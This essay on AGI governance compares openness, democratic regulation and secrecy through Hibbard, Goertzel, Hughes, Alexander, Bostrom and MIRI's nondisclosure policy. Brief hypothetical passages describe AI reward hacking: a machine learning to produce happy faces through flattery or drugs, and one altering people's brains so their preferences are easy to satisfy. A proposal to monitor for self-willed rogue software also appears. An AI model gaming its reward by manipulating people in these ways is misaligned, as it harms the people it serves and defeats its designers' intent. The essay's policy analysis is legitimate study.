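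Goertzel and Pitt said that nobody could rigorously weigh these dangers against the danger of terrorists copying the code. They observed that terrorist groups make little use of the public knowledge about many dangerous technologies. They attributed this to sociology, since people who join such groups tend not to be able to turn cutting-edge knowledge into working systems. But they had no way to estimate how much protection this gives. The protection would also shrink as AI became able to do the engineering, so a successful open AGI project would itself weaken it.

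### The petition of 2016

On 11 March 2016 Hibbard, Goertzel and three others published an article and a petition, both titled *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. In the article, they asked for transparency about how AI works and what its owners use it for. Hibbard, Goertzel and an MIT student, Nick Baladis, had conceived the petition, and iCog Labs, a technology firm in Addis Ababa, put it online.

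The article argued that knowing how AI works would let the world's computer scientists look for vulnerabilities, as the Linux community does. Experimental systems had already reached their goals in ways that broke their designers' unstated assumptions. Knowing what AI is for would let the public resist it. Prospective signatories were asked to imagine an AI that talks as well as a person and slips persuasion into the conversation, or one that models a whole society well enough to use peer pressure. The article also argued that publicity would expose groups that took risks because they were behind in the race, and that people in poor countries could adapt an open technology to local needs without waiting for a corporation to find it profitable.

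The petition did not specify any rules. Hibbard told a member of its discussion group that it was meant only to build support for transparency, so that an informed public could decide on the restrictions. He guessed that monitoring or inspection would depend on how much computing power a project used, much as the scrutiny of weapons and financial institutions depends on scale. Such rules could stop well short of requiring open source. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher in the same group, favoured transparency but objected to combining it with open source, because she thought open-sourcing advanced AI was dangerous.

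Scott Alexander's essay "Should AI Be Open?" made a similar objection, that open source would give dangerous AI to malicious and careless people. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied with the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen had misrepresented what the emissions software in its cars did, and trade-secret protection had made this possible. Alexander had contrasted a "Dr. Evil" and a "Dr. Amoral" with a "Dr. Good", and Hibbard asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good. He expected regulation alone to fail, because AI is so complex that companies could easily capture the regulators.

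Volkswagen is a good example of an apparently respectable company hiding misconduct in code. Publishing the code would probably have exposed the trick sooner, or deterred it. But engineers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions without reading any source code, by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. Independent testers can likewise examine an AI without the public being able to copy it.

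Hibbard wanted every large secret AI project to provoke the kind of outrage that Volkswagen's owners had felt. The best AI developers would then not want to work in secret, and secret projects would fall behind for lack of talent. He took Google DeepMind's open-source releases as a sign that this was already happening. This approach has an advantage over regulation because no inspector has to find the project. But it requires nearly all of the best developers to feel this way, because a few hundred who do not would be enough to staff a laboratory.

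Over the years Hibbard moved back and forth on how much openness to demand. Hibbard (2015), in *AI Development Should Be More Transparent*, accepted that companies have valid reasons for secrecy but asked for a balance with the public interest. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, refused to sign the 23 Asilomar principles because they asked for transparency only about the causes of harm and about judicial decisions. In 2019 he allowed a possible exception for national security, but never for a system that interacts with the public. His 2023 article went furthest, proposing that democracies deny internet access to any AI that communicates with the public unless it is totally transparent. He also rejected auditors who would inspect AI systems but keep the details confidential, since he thought the stakes too high to trust any small group.

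The 2023 proposal is the first of these to include a penalty, which makes it much stronger than a petition. It suits the danger Hibbard feared most, mass persuasion, because persuasion requires an audience. It would do little about a project that avoids the public altogether.

### Goertzel's three ways for things to go wrong

Goertzel answered the petition's critics in his blog post *Transparent AGI* (2016). He accepted that a given AGI might be safer with a chosen group than spread widely. That depends on how good the group really is, how many capable but malicious or irresponsible people there are, how much computing the system needs, and whether the rest of the world would start a fight over being shut out. He objected that the critics treated the AGI as fixed and asked only who should have it, because he thought the way people build an AGI also affects what kind of AGI they get.

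He then compared three ways for things to go wrong: a nasty group might get hold of an AGI, a group with broadly beneficial goals might cause a disaster with one, or an AGI might belong to a group that is not malevolent but has narrow goals, such as profit or national security. He conceded that openness seems to make the nasty group's success more likely. But if openness produces a more robust and beneficial AGI, the other two disasters become less likely, especially the third, because narrow goals lead groups to overlook both risks and promising directions.

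Goertzel gave no numbers. The invented numbers below show how the comparison works, with the simplifying assumption that at most one of the three disasters can happen, so their probabilities can be added.

| Who has the AGI when things go wrong | Closed | Open, and the AGI is better | Open, and the AGI is no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious group | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| A well-meaning group | 10% | 5% | 10% |
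| A narrowly motivated group | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Total | 45% | 35% | 60% |

Openness adds 15 points of risk from malicious groups in both open columns, so it lowers total risk only where a better AGI takes more than 15 points off the other two rows. Goertzel also thought a closed commercial AGI would arouse public anger and attract hackers, and a closed military one could start an arms race. But the case for openness depends mostly on the premise that it makes the AGI itself better.

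He believed it for two main reasons. First, a diverse crowd of smart people without commercial goals would notice things that a company's staff would miss. Second, building an AGI resembles building the core of an operating system, a complex and technically subtle task that open-source programmers have done very well. If a small, careful group could do better still, it could copy the open code and improve it privately.

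Goertzel also accepted that there is a reasonable case for secrecy if AGI turns out to depend on one simple trick that gives its owner a dramatic advantage, provided one trusts the owner. If AGI instead emerges from many components over years of incremental work, he argued, a community has more to contribute, and the design will leak from a large company anyway as employees come and go. He did not claim to have a decisive argument for openness, only that its critics lacked one against it.

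### Open and closed models since 2016

The petition acknowledged that closed projects had much more money, computing power and staff, and aimed to shift the balance. It cited OpenAI, then a few months old, as a well-funded open project. Goertzel's page on transparent AI, however, noted that OpenAI had not committed to long-term openness. In *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016), the discussion thread where Krakovna raised her objection, she quoted an OpenAI researcher who had already called the company's name a misnomer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now keep the weights of their strongest models private, and talented developers have continued to join them.

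Open models have done better than that history suggests. SemiAnalysis scored models on an average of four benchmarks, with the best result of each period set to 100. Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from China, scored 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's combined index. The gap of 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and is up from Epoch's earlier estimate of three months and 7 points.

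The lag looks longer on tests that developers cannot see in advance. In *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. One likely reason is that some developers tune their models to the public tests. This matters for Goertzel's premise because he predicted a more robust AGI, and a model that does worse on unfamiliar questions is less robust. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, as quoted by 4o4 AI, also finds closed models more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

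So far, openness has not produced the better AI, but these figures only partly test the premise. Most leading open-weight models come from companies that train them in private and then release them, whereas Goertzel meant projects like Linux, which a large community writes together. His own work is better evidence about that kind of project. In 2026 he was still developing Hyperon, an open-source AGI framework, and its new agent relied on standard large language models for much of its ability.

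Goertzel told Shapira that he did not expect to raise more money than OpenAI or Anthropic, and that a Linux-style community was the only way to beat them. He hoped to draw on the processors in people's phones and laptops. Linux volunteers needed only a computer and spare time, which is not enough to train a leading AI model. He mentioned a friend, Josef Urban, who is building an open formal library of all mathematics. By Goertzel's account, Urban has ideas and helpers but cannot pay for the server time.

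Hibbard had made a related argument in 2017. He quoted Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, as saying that data is the real barrier in AI and that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only a year or so. Hibbard used this to argue that publishing algorithms does not help malicious people much. By the same reasoning, publishing them does not help an open project much either, though Hibbard did not draw that conclusion.

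These measurements cover only capabilities, so they cannot settle the other half of Goertzel's premise, that an open AGI would be more beneficial. He may still be right that commercial aims blind companies to certain risks. But the choice he described, between a worse closed AGI and a better open one, has not arisen so far. Companies with narrow goals have the best models, and several months later anyone can download something nearly as good, which combines the risk from narrow groups with much of the risk from malicious ones.

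Hibbard's reasoning offers another way to reduce the risk from narrow groups, even if openness does not improve the AI itself. Companies could disclose their purposes, test results and training methods but keep the weights private. This would add much less to the risk from malicious groups than releasing the weights would.

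## The case for democratic control of AGI research

A company that publishes its test results but keeps its weights private still decides which results to publish. Someone needs the power to make it publish the bad ones, and to stop the work if they are bad enough. James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, thought this was a job for elected governments.

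Hughes set out his general position, which he called democratic transhumanism, in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. It combines transhumanist hopes for technology with traditional social democracy. It holds that governments should encourage powerful new technologies, ensure they are safe, and see that everybody shares the benefits. In a 2009 interview on the IEET site, Hughes said that people who held this view had since come to prefer the word "technoprogressive". In their view, democracy needed civil liberties and a fairly equal distribution of wealth and power, but also a strong state.

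### A risk nobody can insure

In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) tried to win over transhumanists, most of whom had until recently been libertarians. Libertarians would usually make the manufacturer of a dangerous product pay for the damage, so that manufacturers buy insurance and insurers charge the careless ones more. Hughes replied that no policy covers the accidental destruction of the biosphere. A firm can lose only what it owns, however many people it harms, so the threat of a lawsuit will not make it careful enough about a risk to everyone. Somebody has to act before the accident, and he thought only governments could.

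He also argued that if the public has to choose between unregulated technology and a ban, frightened people will choose the ban, so those who want the technology should be the first to propose sensible rules. He expected AI to put many people out of work, and thought they would start smashing machines unless the state guaranteed them an income.

The insurance argument applies easily to AGI, because no one could sue after the worst accident. But it shows only that private liability is inadequate, not that governments would do better or what they would do.

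### Detectors, licences and sanctions

Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, responded to Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy had argued in *Wired* in 2000 that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots were uniquely dangerous because they could copy themselves, and that people should stop developing them. Hughes agreed about the danger, but he thought that governments would never accept a ban on technologies that also promised cures and cleaner industry, and that a ban would stop law-abiding countries from researching defences. He preferred the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach to nuclear power, which is to permit peaceful uses and inspect them.

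AI did not fit that model well. Hughes wrote that the idea of a "facility" was irrelevant to AI research, so inspectors would have nowhere to go. A dangerous AI might not even have a builder, because he thought the internet was already complex enough for a machine with a will of its own to emerge there by accident. He therefore proposed monitoring of several kinds:

- The public and private groups that fight computer viruses would also look out for "self-willed" software, in coordination with police and cyberwarfare agencies.
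- Agencies would scan scientific publications for worrying lines of research and for the people pursuing them.
- For certain kinds of research, national and transnational authorities would review papers before publication and could black out parts of them.
- Laboratories would follow common safety standards, keep records, and vet and train their staff.

International agreements would set up the agencies to do this. Countries that did not comply would face penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force.

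That September, Hughes took the argument to the Singularity Institute's annual summit. *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), the transcript of his talk, adds a licensing scheme. He suggested that people should perhaps need a licence for an AI system as dangerous as a car, just as they need one to drive. He compared more powerful systems to nuclear weapons, which he said only governments should own, and suggested that perhaps only governments should own machine intelligence above a certain level. He also suggested that there might be some kinds of machine intelligence that nobody should build.

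His example of an existing threat was the Storm Worm, a malicious program that had reportedly taken over up to two million computers. When researchers repeatedly tried to download it for study, the infected machines attacked them. This is good evidence that software spread across a network can resist investigation, a problem any detector would have to overcome. But the worm's programmers had coded this defence into it, so the attacks are not evidence that a self-willed program can arise by accident.

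Hughes acknowledged that an agency hunting for rogue AI would probably need AI of its own, and he compared the officials in charge of that AI to a soldier trying to control an elephant on a battlefield. He also recounted how governments had resisted arms inspections. Neither the United States nor Russia would accept "anytime, anywhere" inspection of its nuclear sites in the treaties of the early 1990s. In 2001 the Bush administration pulled out of talks on spot checks for biological weapons, to protect the secrets of American biotechnology firms and its own biodefence research. These same governments would have to run Hughes's regime. He admitted that creating it would be as hard as it had been in 1947, when Albert Einstein asked the United Nations for a supranational authority, and said only that there was no other choice.

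He was also wrong about facilities, at least for the leading companies, whose chips fill buildings that inspectors could visit. His description still holds for somebody running a downloaded model at home.

### Hibbard's regulator

Bill Hibbard had noticed that these events lacked anyone like Hughes. In May 2006 he complained in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a web page of dated notes, that the Singularity Summit should include somebody who wanted to regulate AI without banning it. In April 2007 he recommended two of Hughes's essays.

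Hibbard first called for regulation in his 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) argued for it at more length and attacked the Singularity Institute (SIAI) for ignoring politics. He wanted a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules on it, much as governments already restrain companies that make dangerous cars or household chemicals, because he thought owners, not researchers, would decide what the most powerful AIs valued. Whatever the engineers wanted, a corporation would build an AI to pursue profit and a government would build one to pursue political and military power. He expected these AIs to run on $5 billion computers belonging to wealthy organisations, not on $5,000 machines on researchers' desks, and his was the better of the two men's guesses about where the regulator should look.

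In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* (2002), Hibbard argued that regulation should deal with the values that reinforce an intelligent machine's learning. He thought it hopeless to control the machine with a fixed list of laws, since no list covers every case. Under his proposal, happy humans would reinforce the machine's behaviour and unhappy ones would discourage it, and the machine would judge happiness from faces, voices and body language.

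This rule shows what can go wrong. A machine that learns from happy faces will learn whatever makes faces look happy, including flattery and drugs. If Congress had taken Hibbard's advice in 2003, the law would have required a serious design error.

### Why the institute distrusted legislatures

Hibbard's critique of the Singularity Institute's position quotes Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky also thought regulation was unnecessary, because he expected the most advanced projects to attract the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to solve the problem of friendliness.

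Hibbard answered that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. He might have added that a company in a race may not give its staff the time and permission to solve a problem, even if they are able to solve it.

A long argument followed on SL4, a mailing list for discussing the Singularity, and *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) replied to the objections. Some critics claimed that officials were too stupid to understand AI designs. Hibbard answered that the Manhattan Project's scientists had been government employees, and that designers would have to convince the regulator, as with any dangerous technology. Others objected that rules would slow down the honest projects and let an outlaw finish first. Hibbard thought that outlaws would be slower still, because they would have to hide their computers, staff and network use. A government worried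 enough about outlaws could also fund a safe project larger than any they could afford. He called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem" and could only hope that democracies would build AGI first.

In the same exchange, Goertzel traced most of the disagreement to how fast AGI would arrive. Governments would have time for regulation and careful review if it came gradually, but not if one team had a radical insight and its system then improved itself very fast. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the explosive stage. He thought regulation in 2003 would do harm and wanted it to begin once machines showed real intelligence.

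His plan therefore depends heavily on timing. The public has to notice, politicians have to respond, and an agency has to recruit people who understand the technology, all within the interval he predicted. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) report Goertzel and Pitt's worry that regulation might need an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that convinces everyone AGI is possible, but that human-level AGI might follow soon afterwards, while countries would take much longer to negotiate a treaty.

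Hibbard complained in 2008 that the institute wanted strict constraints on AI but scorned politics. He asked whether it meant to build a friendly AI that would take over the world before governments could react. He also found it strange that an organisation with so little respect for public opinion put so much effort into publicity, though he acknowledged that its leadership was becoming more varied.

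The charge of inconsistency is fair. If one careless project can kill everybody, caution by the other projects is not enough, and something has to stop the careless one. The institute could either build AGI first or persuade somebody powerful enough to stop the careless project to do so. To build it first, a small non-profit would have had to beat much richer organisations while solving a harder problem than theirs.

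The institute's side later moved some way toward Hibbard's position. Kaj Sotala was working for the institute when he and Roman Yampolskiy wrote their survey, which listed regulation among the most promising medium-term responses. They reached this view even though they thought that law tends to lag behind technology, that most academics did not take AGI seriously as a threat, and that a single country's refusal to cooperate might be catastrophic. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky asked governments to halt large training runs worldwide.

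Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe a treaty, proposed by Wilson, that would partly get around legislators' ignorance. A body of experts would decide whether a line of research gave a "reasonable level of concern". If so, every member state would have to regulate or pause it. Politicians would only have to agree in advance to act on the experts' advice. However, the most important decision would then pass from elected politicians to appointed experts.

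### Seeing and deciding

Brin's scheme relies mainly on exposure to correct misconduct. Hughes also valued an open society, and he thought the main dangers came from secret military programmes and groups hiding in closed regimes. But he counted on unions and civic organisations to raise the alarm with an agency that had the power to act.

Dale Carrico, a critic of both Brin and the transhumanists, explained why the agency matters, though he was not writing about AI. In *EIV. Truths to Power* (2005), a post on his blog Amor Mundi, he critiqued a fable from Brin's *The Transparent Society*. In a kingdom where most people are blind, one person in a hundred has gained sight by eating a very bitter fruit. The blind let the sighted police the kingdom and give directions, until they hear that some of the sighted are lying. A little girl then tells everyone to stop complaining, eat the fruit and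 look for themselves.

Carrico objected to the assumption that everyone who can see an event sees the same thing. Brin had asked whether people would still agonise over the Kennedy assassination if fifty cameras had filmed it instead of Abraham Zapruder's one. Carrico asked whose cameras they were, because matching footage would settle very little if most of them belonged to people with an interest in one version of events. He added that even abundant evidence can be buried by spam or a well-timed scandal.

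If an AI company published every safety test it ran, its own scientists might find the results reassuring while outside critics found the same results alarming. More cameras would not settle that disagreement. Someone would still have to decide whether the next training run went ahead, and the company would make that decision unless the law gave it to someone else.

Carrico would not have given the job to Hughes's movement, which he mocked as "a presumably more progressive Robot Cult" in *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (Amor Mundi, 2009). But his argument about Brin does not depend on his opinion of Hughes.

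Democratic control also differs from open source because a regulator can read a design in confidence. Disclosure to the regulator may therefore be enough to have a design checked without handing it to malicious people. Hughes was willing to go further and restrict what scientists published. Goertzel and Pitt preferred openness to regulation and would have strongly opposed such restrictions. Hibbard wanted both a regulator and open source, since he thought that designers working in secret would be tempted to serve themselves.

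A regulator can also end up listening mostly to industry. Hughes cited campaigners' complaints that the Codex Alimentarius, the international body for food standards, consulted far more corporate representatives than public health advocates. His remedy was to keep up popular pressure on the agencies. Voters can do that only if they know something about what an agency is doing, so a regulator that receives all its information in confidence still has to publish its decisions and its reasons.

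### What the public thinks now

Hibbard predicted in 2003 that when machines began to surprise people with their intelligence, many would be frightened and politicians would get excited. The first part of his prediction has come true in the United States, where polls find that most adults think AI is developing too fast and that more people view it negatively than positively.

Politicians have responded too, but Congress has not yet passed any of the major bills to regulate the most advanced AI, so the institute's doubts about the speed of legislatures look reasonable so far. Its other worry, that the public would misunderstand the problem, is harder to judge from these polls. People who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about losing their jobs rather than about the extinction that the institute spent years warning of. Even those who fear extinction might want a regulator, an outright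 ban, or no government involvement at all, so a majority for slowing down does not yet mean that most people support any particular way of doing it.

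## The case for keeping AGI designs secret

James Hughes was willing to let officials black out parts of scientific papers. Many of the people who worried most about Friendly AI thought researchers should withhold dangerous work voluntarily. Most of them did not object to the public knowing who was building AGI and why, but they wanted to keep secret the methods, code and trained weights, which a careless reader could use.

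### Why publication would help the careless

The argument for secrecy starts from the claim that an unfriendly AGI is easier to build than a friendly one. A careless builder only needs a machine that pursues its goals competently, and nearly any goal will do, while a careful builder must also give it the right goal, which nobody knows how to write down. Even an attractive goal can go wrong. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a machine trying to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they want things that are easy to supply.

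In a strategy conversation published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), formerly the Singularity Institute, Luke Muehlhauser guessed that the fastest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He compared a friendly AGI to autopilot software, for which engineers choose a different architecture because they need guarantees about its behavior. Yudkowsky thought a careful builder might reuse parts of someone else's kluge, such as its vision system, but probably could not make the whole thing friendly afterwards. He therefore had little hope that bringing a list of safety results to a reckless project at the last minute would help.

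Publishing AGI designs can be dangerous because a careless project can use them to overtake a careful one. Suppose the careful project is six years ahead, and making its AGI friendly adds five years to the work of making it intelligent. If it keeps its methods secret, it finishes a year before its rival. If it publishes them, the rival catches up at once, skips the five years of safety work and finishes first.

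The example only works if the careful project is ahead, since a project that is behind knows little that its rivals need. It also only works if making an AGI safe continues to take a long time. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher who took part in the 2013 conversation, doubted that builders must design safety in from the beginning. He thought that the more technical safety research is done, the later builders can add safety. If he is right, publishing safety research shortens the five years for everybody, and even a careless project might then do the safety work.

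### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The blogger Scott Alexander took up the argument in *Should AI Be Open?*, posted on Slate Star Codex in December 2015, days after Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI. The post opens with a fable set in the 1920s, in which some elites fear that whichever country gets the atomic bomb first will rule the world. Their physicists find a way to build one from the parts of a Model T Ford, and they post the instructions to every household. But a builder who gets anything slightly wrong blows up the hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

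A journalist asked OpenAI's founders whether they would be empowering "Dr. Evil", and Altman answered that many AIs in the hands of mostly good people would contain him. Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong thing to worry about, because it would be more than people had any right to expect if anybody, even Dr. Evil, had usable control over the first superintelligence.

Alexander was more worried about Dr. Amoral, who means no harm but wants to finish first. Dr. Good will test an AI until confident in it, even if that takes years, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the race would be unfair, with the best researchers joining Dr. Good. Open source removes that advantage, because Dr. Amoral can download the work of Dr. Good's team and switch it on while they are still testing, and the most careless person in the world then sets the speed of AI research.

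Alexander agreed that openness could stop a single owner of AI from becoming too powerful. But he thought this benefit applied only if takeoff is slow and AI is easy to control, and in that case he expected governments to break up a monopoly or regulate it. If AI went from the level of a cow to far beyond human level in a month, nobody would have time to use their own copy. Extinction also worried him more than Google taking over the world. Hibbard ranked those two dangers in the opposite order, which explains much of their disagreement about openness.

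OpenAI's own leaders took the argument seriously. In 2016, after somebody recommended Alexander's essay to Musk, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman his response to it. In the passage quoted by Willison (2024), Sutskever accepted that if takeoff is fast and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment. Musk replied "Yup", according to emails OpenAI later published.

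Alexander has since narrowed his objection. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, he explained in 2026 that he and others had expected AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with an open model could become their own leading laboratory. Training now takes so much computing power that people who download a model can use it but mostly cannot develop it further, and he has become neutral about open weights. His change of mind weakens the case for secret weights more than the case for secret *methods*. A paper on a better way to train models is of little use to somebody at home but very useful to a company with a large data centre, the kind of reader Sutskever had in mind.

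### Ideas, data and attention

A secret can do damage even when very little of it gets out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked through the possibilities in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Of the many types he listed, these matter most for AGI:

- *Data hazard.* The danger lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. For AI, the closest equivalents are training code and weights.
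- *Idea hazard.* The general idea is enough, because a well-prepared reader can work out the rest. Bostrom's example is the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission. Simply demonstrating that something is possible can also help people who want to copy it.
- *Attention hazard.* The information is already public, but somebody points to it. A person who wants to do harm has countless options to search through, and a public debate about the worst of them shortens the search.

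On this account, even modest disclosures by an AGI project carry some risk. A laboratory that announces a surprising new ability shows every rival that the ability is within reach, even if it reveals nothing about its methods. Attention hazards are a particular problem for advocates of transparency, because someone who exposes a rogue project and explains clearly what makes it dangerous also tells other reckless people what to try.

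Bostrom catalogued the hazards but left weighing harms against benefits for elsewhere, and he did not conclude that people should suppress everything of this kind. He also warned that clumsy suppression backfires, because an adversary who notices the effort will guess that the secret is valuable. Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

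He also made a point about military research that applies quite well to a leading AI company. Secrets may leak faster the further ahead the leader gets, perhaps because nobody can keep more than about one generation of weapons hidden. If so, a leader who rushes ahead gains little extra lead and mostly brings everyone more destructive weapons sooner. To stay ahead for as long as possible, the leader should advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. A careful AGI project that accepted this reasoning would have to limit its pace as well as its publications.

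### Openness and the leader's margin

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) treated openness as a set of separate choices, each a matter of degree. His most extreme example, and about as close as he came to sousveillance, was a laboratory with always-on webcams and microphones that would let outsiders listen in on research conversations and management meetings.

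He judged each kind of openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who command such an AI to use it for the common good.

| What a developer discloses | Main effects | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and scientific ideas | Rivals catch up, which makes it harder to pause for safety. A small group is less likely to keep all the benefits. | Risky near the end of the race, less so early on |
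| Safety methods | Other developers can use and improve them. | Good, if little else leaks with them |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Governments and the public can prepare or step in. Rivals may race harder. | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Projects with widely shared goals win support, and rivals have less reason to fear losing. | Generally good |

Bostrom's main worry about sharing code and science was that it would tighten the race. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be close behind the leader. Suppose the final safety work has to wait until the rest of the AI is finished, and then takes six months. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a month's lead has to either skip it or let somebody less careful go ahead. The same choice arises if safety makes the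 AI perform worse. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer with a large lead could accept.

Closed developers may already have little room to pause. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, estimated that the best closed models were about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. If he is right and a closed developer paused for six months, models about as good as its own would then be available to download.

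Bostrom also gave a reason to involve outsiders. Developers can fool themselves more easily about whether their AI is safe than about what it can do, because capability is tested all the time and safety often is not. Outside researchers can correct this optimism, and they have less to gain from shipping the product. He thought openness might instead make an unusually conscientious group's project less safe, since it would bring in people who care less about safety.

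Bostrom's arguments cast doubt on Brin's hope that rival AIs would restrain one another. He pointed out that developers who share code will tend to build similar AIs, which may then all have the same flaw. He added that having many competing humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived beside them.

Anything published long before AGI arrives would probably have spread by then anyway, so a project could be open in its early years and close later, much as Sutskever proposed. But Bostrom saw that this gives up one of the main attractions of openness, because a company that can close whenever it likes has not really promised to share anything.

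### One mistake among ten groups

Bostrom argued that the more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. He and two colleagues had elsewhere called a more general version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse". When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for everybody.

Suppose ten laboratories have each discovered the same dangerous method, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging that it is safe to publish. Each one holds back with probability 0.95. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 0.60. Therefore:

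P(at least one publishes) = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If ten laboratories independently decide whether to release a dangerous method, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly releasing it, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will. With fifty laboratories, the chance is 92 percent. To bring the risk from ten laboratories down to 5 percent, each would have to cut its chance of error to about half a percent.

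Real laboratories do not judge independently. They read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so they will often make the same mistakes, which brings the total risk back down toward 5 percent. The calculation is still a good reason for caution, because a laboratory that wrongly keeps a method secret can publish it later, but publication cannot be undone.

The arithmetic does not favour total secrecy, though. If the ten laboratories shared their findings in confidence and published only when at least six of them judged it safe, the chance of a wrongful release would drop to about three in a million on the same assumptions. They can do this only if they know about one another. If ten projects hide from each other completely, the unilateralist's curse is worse, because each decides alone whether its AGI is safe to switch on.

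### MIRI stops publishing

In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because the release would help safety. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about the misuse of AI. At the time, most AI researchers posted their papers online for anyone to read.

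MIRI was working on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend, and Soares could not tell in advance whether a good theory of alignment would also make AI more powerful. He said the theory might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors in a computer's calculations but does nothing to speed them up. In that case, MIRI should publish it as widely as possible. But it might also turn out to be like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but which researchers relied on to develop the machine learning that can. Publishing that kind of theory might do harm, and it could take years to find out which kind MIRI had.

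Soares also had a psychological reason for secrecy. Researchers who expected to publish were avoiding ideas that might prove dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. This is plausible, but the evidence is the impressions of a small group that already took such dangers very seriously. Soares expected the policy to reduce recruitment and outside criticism and to leave donors unable to see what they were funding, but he still thought it would speed up the research overall.

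Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". It had aimed to find a foundation for building AI that did not depend on the usual way of training neural networks. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. Soares did not know whether it failed because the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Most of MIRI's other research was also still secret, though it had published some, including new mathematical models of agents.

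Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since research this ambitious often fails in public too. But it kept outsiders from helping Soares work out which of his three explanations was right, and other researchers may waste time on the same dead end. The policy did keep any dangerous insights from spreading, though outsiders cannot judge whether there were any.

MIRI later moved toward talking to the public. In *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, it put policy and communications ahead of research and set out to persuade governments to halt progress toward AI that is smarter than humans. The update also says that Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to build such AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this was completely wrong, and the institute changed course around 2003. By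 its own later standards, the institute had been a Dr. Amoral until then, though it sincerely believed it was a Dr. Good.

### Who checks Dr. Good?

Most of the case for secrecy would still allow a project to disclose its purpose. Victoria Krakovna objected to the open-source part of the 2016 petition but still considered it very important to be transparent about what AI is used for and how it works. She told Hibbard she worried that laypeople could do harm with buggy code and that bad actors could exploit code that lacked safeguards against them. She did not say how much detail "how it works" should include. A detailed enough explanation would become an idea hazard, but a company could publish a good deal about its systems before reaching that point.

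Hibbard, replying to Alexander, expected the first human-level AIs to need computing power that only a few institutions have, so he thought governments could find and stop a secret Dr. Evil or Dr. Amoral. He didn't object to the Dr. Goods becoming rich and famous, as long as the world could see what they had built, because otherwise no one would know whether they were good.

I think that question is the strongest reply to the case for secrecy. We know Dr. Good is good only because Alexander tells us so. In reality, Dr. Amoral would also promise careful testing and might well believe the promise, and if both worked in secret, nobody else could tell them apart. OpenAI's leaders, for example, privately agreed to share less as AI got closer, while the company's name and its founders' interviews advertised openness. They may have had excellent reasons, but the public learned this only years later,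 when OpenAI published the emails during a dispute with Musk.

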